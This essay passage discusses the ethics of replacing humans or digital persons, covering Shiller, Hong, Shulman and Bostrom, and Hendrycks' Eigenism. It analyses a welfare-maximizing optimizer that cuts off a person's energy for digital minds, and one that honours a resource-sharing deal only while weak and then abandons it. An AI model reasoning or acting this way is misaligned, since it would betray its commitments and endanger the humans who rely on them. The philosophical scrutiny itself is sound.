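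An optimizer that managed the power grid and the food supply could also get around the constraint against killing by ceasing to provide for the student and giving the energy to digital minds. Whether this is killing her or letting her die seems to depend on whether the energy was hers. If she owned it, cutting her off looks like taking what she needs to live, and Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories often forbid giving away other people's possessions. If she relied on a public payment that she had no special right to, a constraint against killing might not apply.

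The digital minds might also have a higher moral status than the student does. Shulman and Bostrom call such beings *super-patients*. The idea is controversial because many people think nothing could have a higher status than a human being. But McMahan ties status to psychological capacities, and he hasn't said whether status stops rising once those capacities reach some level. If it doesn't, the constraint against deleting a digital mind with superhuman capacities could be stronger than the constraint against killing the student.

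### Newer versions of digital persons

A digital mind could be a person in the sense used in this debate, if it were self-conscious and wanted its own life to continue. It would be much easier to replace than the student, because an operator who deletes it can immediately use the hardware to run a copy of the latest edition. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make such deletions very frequent. Many digital minds could have the psychology of adults and the potential to live for centuries, but exist for only a few weeks before something more profitable replaced them.

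Deleting one digital mind to run another fits the premises of the replaceability argument better than any farm does. The deletion can be painless, the new mind runs only because the old one has gone, and the designers may have made it happier. Suppose an operator replaces a digital person with a new edition every month. Over a year, twelve persons live on hardware that could have supported one. On the total view, this is at least as good as a single life of twelve months, and better if each edition is happier than the last. The family in Lockwood's example treats its puppies in much the same way. Shulman and Bostrom add that if death is bad in itself, and not only because of the life it prevents, then rapid turnover multiplies that badness per year of life.

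A welfare optimizer that had replaced the student with 120 digital minds would replace those minds too if doing so produced more welfare. If the next version needed half the energy, the energy used to run each of the 120 could run two new minds instead.

The other views protect digital persons on the same terms as human ones. Deleting a digital person who wants to go on living frustrates that desire, and on Singer's debit model, creating a replacement with new desires doesn't make up for it. But a designer could make digital minds that didn't care whether they continued. Singer's desire-based objection wouldn't apply to deleting them, although they might be as intelligent and self-aware as any human. McMahan's view is harder to evade this way, because a being can have an interest in its future without wanting that future. If a digital mind would remember today's experiences tomorrow and carry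 on with today's projects, deleting it tonight would deprive it of a future in which it has an interest.

It isn't always clear when a digital person has died. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Chandaria and colleagues list deletion among the harms we might do to conscious systems by failing to recognize them. They also report that the philosopher David Chalmers has distinguished several things we might be talking to when we talk to a language model, including the model itself, the hardware running it, and the thread of a single conversation. Closing a conversation for good could end a life if the thread is the conscious subject, but might not if the model is.

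The answer also affects whether upgrading a mind counts as replacing it. Suppose a new edition inherits the old one's memories, character and plans. Parfit would say the old mind has kept what matters in survival, so the upgrade would hardly count as replacing anyone. On McMahan's view, a person survives only if the same brain keeps working. If the hardware is equivalent to the brain, then in an upgrade that restarts the mind on a different machine, the old mind would die and a very similar one would be created.

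Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, treats the ability to copy, reset and restore software as a reason to deny that AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. Being able to restore a mind would make deleting it less final, but it doesn't show that the mind feels nothing while it is running, and a backup that nobody restores does not help it. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue more narrowly that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, they would lack the unified and lasting consciousness that personhood requires. If they are right, then on Singer's earlier view such systems might be merely conscious, and an operator could make up for deleting one by starting another.

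Operators could also store a digital person instead of deleting it. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, distinguish permanent deletion from a reversible suspension that saves a system's weights and state. They argue that U.S. law could allow suspension for safety reasons even if some AI systems were legal persons. They are concerned with dangerous systems, but the distinction also matters for replacing obsolete ones. An operator could suspend the old edition, run the new one, and later run the old one again. If the operator never resumed the old edition, it would lose the same future as if it had been deleted.

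## Replacing humanity as a whole

Humanity could end without anyone being killed. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from eight billion to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Everyone would live a full life, and digital minds could take over the land and energy that people no longer needed.

Most of the protections described so far would not apply. McMahan's constraint forbids killing, and this kind of replacement involves none. The humans the digital minds replace never exist, so they have no interests or desires. On the prior-existence view, which counts only those who will exist whatever we decide, their absence is no loss. That view gives us no reason to create the digital minds for their own sake, but it permits people to create them simply because they prefer artificial children to human ones.

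Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and a preference utilitarian can count that desire against replacing humanity. But the desire is a reason against replacement only as long as people have it.

### Shiller's argument

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should bring about the end of humanity and its replacement by artificial minds. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes that we can fairly easily leave out the failings that evolution gave us, such as aging, cruelty, prejudice and desires that nothing could satisfy.

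He adds to these the *Future Beneficence Principle*, under which we should make future generations much better off whenever this would require a comparatively small sacrifice from us. The principle applies even when our choice changes who those future beings are.

Shiller defends the principle mainly by arguing that most of us already accept a similar one about harm. We think it wrong to make ourselves somewhat better off when doing so causes far greater harm to future generations, even if our choice also determines who will live then. This is why Business as Usual seems wrong. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts the principle about harm should also accept the one about benefit.

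Even if lowering people's welfare is worse than failing to raise it, choosing the worse future doesn't lower any particular person's welfare, because different policies lead to different people. A rule against lowering welfare could then only forbid choosing the outcome with less welfare, which is the same as requiring the outcome with more. Shiller also doubts that history is already on a path against which we could measure harm, since so much depends on what we choose. He adds that nearly every important policy will do both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly adopt any of them.

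Applying the principle, Shiller argues that human lives are far from the best possible, and that the resources that support them could support artificial beings with much better lives. He concludes that once we can create such beings, we should let humanity die out and use our resources for them.

McMahan's objection to Parfit's cases has less force here, because the same number of individuals would exist if each couple had one artificial child instead of one human child. Somebody who sees no reason to add happy people to the world could still think that the next generation, if there is one, should be the happier of the two possible generations. Shiller needs a reason to add people only when he argues from efficiency, on the grounds that the land and energy that support one human might support many artificial beings.

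He rules out force and suicide, and doesn't say anyone should stop people from having children. He leaves open whether we have an obligation to give way, claiming only that it would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do.

The principle applies only if we would sacrifice comparatively little, and Shiller thinks the last humans could live comfortably, with each other and their artificial descendants for company. Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives reasons to doubt this, citing the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that many of us would become despondent if we knew that humanity was about to end, because much of what we do would lose its point. Scheffler had in mind an imminent end with no successors, and people might feel differently about one that was centuries away and left happy successors behind. Nobody knows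 how they would feel, so Shiller has to assume that the sacrifice would be small.

Shiller considers the objection that imperfections give human life its depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whichever imperfections make a life better. It would be a remarkable coincidence if human imperfections were the right ones, and we don't teach children to mismanage money so that their later solvency will mean more. Shiller also considers the suggestion that we should improve human beings instead. He replies that it will probably be easier to build new minds than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need food and space.

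The third objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world. Shiller thinks artificial beings could be more varied than we are. He also doubts that it is fair to create individuals who will be worse off just to increase variety. But he accepts that we might keep a token number of humans in small communities. He concedes more here than he suggests, because humanity would then not be extinct.

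Shiller also says that his argument can be read as a *reductio*, which shows that a set of assumptions is mistaken because they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. Someone who rejects the conclusion could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have done so, hold that something about humans is irreplaceable, or say that we owe future generations very little. He thinks the first answer is reasonable but precarious, since a better understanding of minds could undermine it.

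### Would anything be lost?

Torres separates the process of *Going Extinct* from the condition of *Being Extinct*. On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so it would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. *Further-loss views* add that the absence of humanity would itself be bad, because everything that could have followed would be lost. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. *Pro-extinctionist* views hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most people who hold them oppose killing anyone. Torres favors an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

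Many further-loss views don't rule out replacing humanity. On the total view, extinction would be a huge loss because so many happy lives would never exist, but happy digital minds would supply such lives. Torres points out that some writers define "humanity" broadly enough to include these successors. Nick Bostrom, for example, has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction even if one of them hopes that machines will replace us.

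The other losses Torres lists also depend on what the successors are like. If humans matter because they are the only moral agents in the universe, artificial moral agents would make up for their loss. If extinction is bad because it would leave science unfinished, the machines could finish it. Scheffler's own reason is harder to answer. He thinks valuing something, such as singing, friendship, family celebrations or jokes, involves wanting it to last. Someone who values these as *human* activities has a reason to want humans to continue, even if machines would enjoy their own celebrations more.

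Much more would be lost if the successors weren't conscious. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed preparing artificial successors in case a catastrophe destroyed humanity. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their proposal, suggests that few of us would want extra years of life if we had to spend them like sleepwalkers, aware of nothing, even if we wrote books or became superb pianists during those years. It also suggests that a world of unconscious machines making discoveries that nobody ever experiences might have little value. This is a good reason not to hand the world to machines whose consciousness is in doubt, but it does not apply to the conscious beings that Shiller assumes.

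### One swap at a time

In *Group prioritarianism*, Frank Hong (2024) shows that one has to accept little to favour a world without humans. He supposes that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with a hundred times as much welfare. His principle of *Beneficent Replacement* holds that replacing one happy human with ten such minds makes a population better, if everything else stays the same.

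If a future population of 100 humans uses all available resources, replacing one human with ten digital minds gives a better population, and so does replacing each of the others in turn. If each population is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the last population, which contains no humans, is the best. The steps compare possible future populations, so they needn't involve killing anyone.

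The table gives each human 1 unit of welfare and each digital mind 100.

| Humans | Digital minds | Total welfare | Average welfare | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 99 | 10 | 1,099 | 10.1 | 199 |
| 50 | 500 | 50,050 | 91 | 5,050 |
| 1 | 990 | 99,001 | 99.9 | 9,901 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last column represents *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A simple way to express this is to take the square root of each individual's welfare. A digital mind then counts for 10 instead of 100, but ten of them together still count for 100, compared with 1 for the human. Hong notes that even if we ignored all welfare above the human maximum, ten beings would still replace one.

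A *critical-level* view counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. On these figures, such a view would reject the swap only if the threshold were above 111 units. It would then imply that even the digital minds made the world worse by existing.

On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody, so replacing humanity with digital minds would not be an improvement. But Hong points out that defenders of this view can't hold that the two populations are equally good. Suppose they were, and that one of the digital minds could have been happier. The population with the happier mind would be better than the original digital one, and therefore better than the human one, even though it is better for nobody in the human one. Defenders must instead hold that the human and digital populations can't be compared,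 so they can't say that replacing humanity would make the world worse.

### Counting groups as well as individuals

Hong wants a theory that considers only welfare and still implies that replacing humanity would be worse. He asks us to choose between a nature reserve, which would give each of 100 polar bears 5 units of welfare a year, and a shopping mall, which would destroy the bears' habitat and give each of 1,000 people 1 unit a year. The mall produces 1,000 units and the reserve only 500, but many people would choose the reserve. Hong suggests that we should be fair to groups as well as to individuals, which would explain this choice without assuming that biodiversity has value of its own.

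On his view, we first add up the welfare within each group and then give each additional unit less weight the more the group already has. Suppose humans receive *x* percent of all resources and digital minds receive *y* percent, and that digital minds get a thousand times as much welfare from the same resources. If we use square roots, the value of the outcome is

√x + √(1000y), where x + y = 100.

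The division is best when a small extra amount would add value at the same rate on either side. The rate is 1/(2√x) on the human side and √1000/(2√y) on the digital side. These are equal when *y* is 1,000 times *x*, so humans should get 100/1001 percent, or about 0.1 percent.

With logarithms, the value becomes log x + log y + log 1000. The last term is the same however we divide the resources, so the digital minds' efficiency no longer affects the best division, and each group should get half.

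Both versions rule out Beneficent Replacement, but they differ in how much it would be worth sacrificing to keep humans. On the square-root version, the best division scores 316.39, and giving everything to the digital minds scores 316.23. Losing humanity would make the outcome only about 0.05 percent worse, so a slight improvement in the digital minds' lives could make up for it. On the logarithmic version, a group with no welfare scores minus infinity, so nothing could make up for its absence. The same would hold for any other group that counted, however small. If a group's past welfare also counts, as Hong elsewhere allows, the loss would be finite. Hong doesn't settle which function is right, so his theory could imply almost anything between a tiny share for humans and an equal one.

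Hong acknowledges another awkward result of the view. A world might contain a few very happy royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If the value of a group's welfare levels off quickly enough, adding one royal with a merely acceptable life could be better than doubling the welfare of everyone in the larger population.

### What counts as a group?

Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual counts as a separate group, and something like the total view if everyone belongs to a single group. Beneficent Replacement is acceptable on both views, so his defense of humanity depends on putting humans in one group and digital minds in another.

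Hong suggests that groups matter when belonging to them explains large differences in welfare. Humans and digital minds would qualify, but people whose surnames begin with K would not. Digital minds may not form a single group, however. Shulman and Bostrom expect some of them to differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If there were ten kinds, each a thousand times as efficient as humans, the human share would fall from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent with square roots, and from a half to one eleventh with logarithms. With logarithms and 999 kinds, it would be a thousandth.

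Dividing a group can also seem to improve the world. If a group has 1,000 units of welfare, the square root of that welfare is about 32. If half its members slightly oppress the other half, creating two groups with 500 and 499 units, the square roots add up to about 45. To avoid saying that oppression makes the world better, Hong holds that we can't compare populations that contain different groups. But then creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either, which he admits is unwelcome.

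The same principle may weaken Hong's case against replacement. A world without humans seems to contain different groups from a world with them, in which case we couldn't compare the two. To say that replacing humanity is worse, he seems to need humans to count as a group even after they have died out.

Hong admits that he has no full theory of groups. He thinks we should decide which groups matter partly by considering which distributions of welfare seem better. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it limits what the theory can prove. If we separate humans from digital minds because we already think that humanity should survive, the theory can help us organize that belief, but it gives Shiller little reason to share it.

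### One ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that doesn't require a new theory of value. They compare three policies.

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 percent as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think C may also be more than 90 percent as good as A for ordinary humans, because digital minds could make the world much richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, the ten-thousandth that humans keep under C would be a hundred times what humanity has now. People who aren't sure which moral theory is true, or who will win a conflict over resources, therefore have good reason to agree on C in advance.

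Hong's square-root formula gives the same division if digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient as humans. But the human share is part of the best outcome on Hong's theory, whereas it is a concession on the total view.

This is why a strict maximizer would refuse C if it could safely have B. Suppose all available resources could support a million billion digital minds. The human share could then support 100 billion of them, and on the total view their happiness would far outweigh ours. They would be only a tiny fraction of the total, but a maximizer chooses the best outcome even when another is nearly as good.

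A maximizer might still accept C while it was weak. If B is worth 100, C is worth 99.99 and A is worth almost nothing, C has the higher expected value whenever holding out for B carries more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of ending up with A. Once the maximizer controlled the resources, that risk would disappear, and so would its reason to keep the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom accept that on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, we should "let humanity perish" if we are no longer useful. They think keeping the agreement is harder than describing it.

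Humans could lose their share even if nobody were a utilitarian. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income from a fund large enough to support eight billion people. If 800 billion digital minds gain the same right, each payment falls to about a hundredth of its original size, which might keep a digital mind running but wouldn't feed a person. Digital minds would also have most of the votes.

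Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting how fast digital minds may multiply. They point out that we would probably restrict human reproduction too if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the human share. They note that we already protect some minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But it may be wrong to design a mind to consent to an arrangement that favors its designers, and we would object to shaping children's wishes so precisely.

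### Do humans deserve priority?

*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) argues that many ordinary views about what gives a being moral standing threaten the priority we give to humans. Suppose that a being's claim on us is proportional to its capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. The world's insects, which number about ten billion billion, would then together count for more than a thousand times as much as humanity. If moral standing depends instead on the ability to deliberate consciously, future AI systems might have at least as much of that ability as we do.

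People often say that humans rank above other animals because of our reason, emotional depth or creativity. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously convenient to deny that a being with more of these qualities would rank above us. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, one of three writers whose books they review, thinks the best population in the long run will probably consist of either far more beings that are much smaller than us or far fewer that are much larger. He still favors giving humans some priority for now, partly because we need to look after ourselves to help others later. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this protects humans only temporarily.

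They argue only that *if* these views are right, human priority is in doubt. They don't conclude that we should sacrifice humans, and they leave readers free to reject the views instead. Humanity could also lose its priority without being replaced, since it could have to share most of its resources and still survive, as it would under policy C.

The debate became more political in 2026. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes growing support for "AI successionism", the idea that humanity should give way to AI, although some of its supporters oppose any violence. In September, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) called utilitarian influence at AI companies a threat to human survival. The essay dismisses the 0.01 percent as a "sliver" and predicts that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose AIs. That follows for a strict maximizer but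 is less certain for actual people, many of whom give some weight to other moral theories. The essay cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and much of the essay's other evidence is about personal ties, which are weak evidence of what anyone would do.

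The essay, which the forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* attributes to Dan Hendrycks, recommends that AI systems follow his theory instead. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes that an agent should multiply each being's well-being by how closely that being is connected to the agent, and add up the results. The connection depends on how much of the agent's identity the other being carries, including shared memories and relationships. If many beings carry the same piece of information, each gets only a share of the credit for it. Hendrycks hopes that AI systems that have long lived and worked with particular people would then see those people's welfare as part of their own.

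Because beings divide the credit, adding more of them doesn't increase their combined weight indefinitely, whereas it would if every existing person got a fixed bonus. Suppose nine tenths of a woman's identity consists of memories and relationships that only she and the people close to her carry, and one tenth consists of traits that every intelligent mind shares. Then the combined weight of digital strangers could never exceed 0.1, even if there were a trillion of them.

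However, the weight doesn't limit how happy the digital strangers can be. If each human has 1 unit of well-being, a world with only humans scores 1 for this woman. A world with only digital strangers, each with 100 units, scores 10, so she should prefer the world without humans. Here the theory resembles the average view, on which Hong's swaps were also acceptable. A critical reply, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, also compares it to average utilitarianism and objects that dividing concern among copies has terrible results. For example, if a vast number of copies of one man were already suffering, creating 100 quadrillion more would hardly count as bad.

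Hendrycks thinks stable values will filter out traits that everyone shares. The digital strangers would then count for nothing, and the woman should prefer the world with humans. But a human stranger on the other side of the world may share little with her except those traits, and would then count for almost nothing too.
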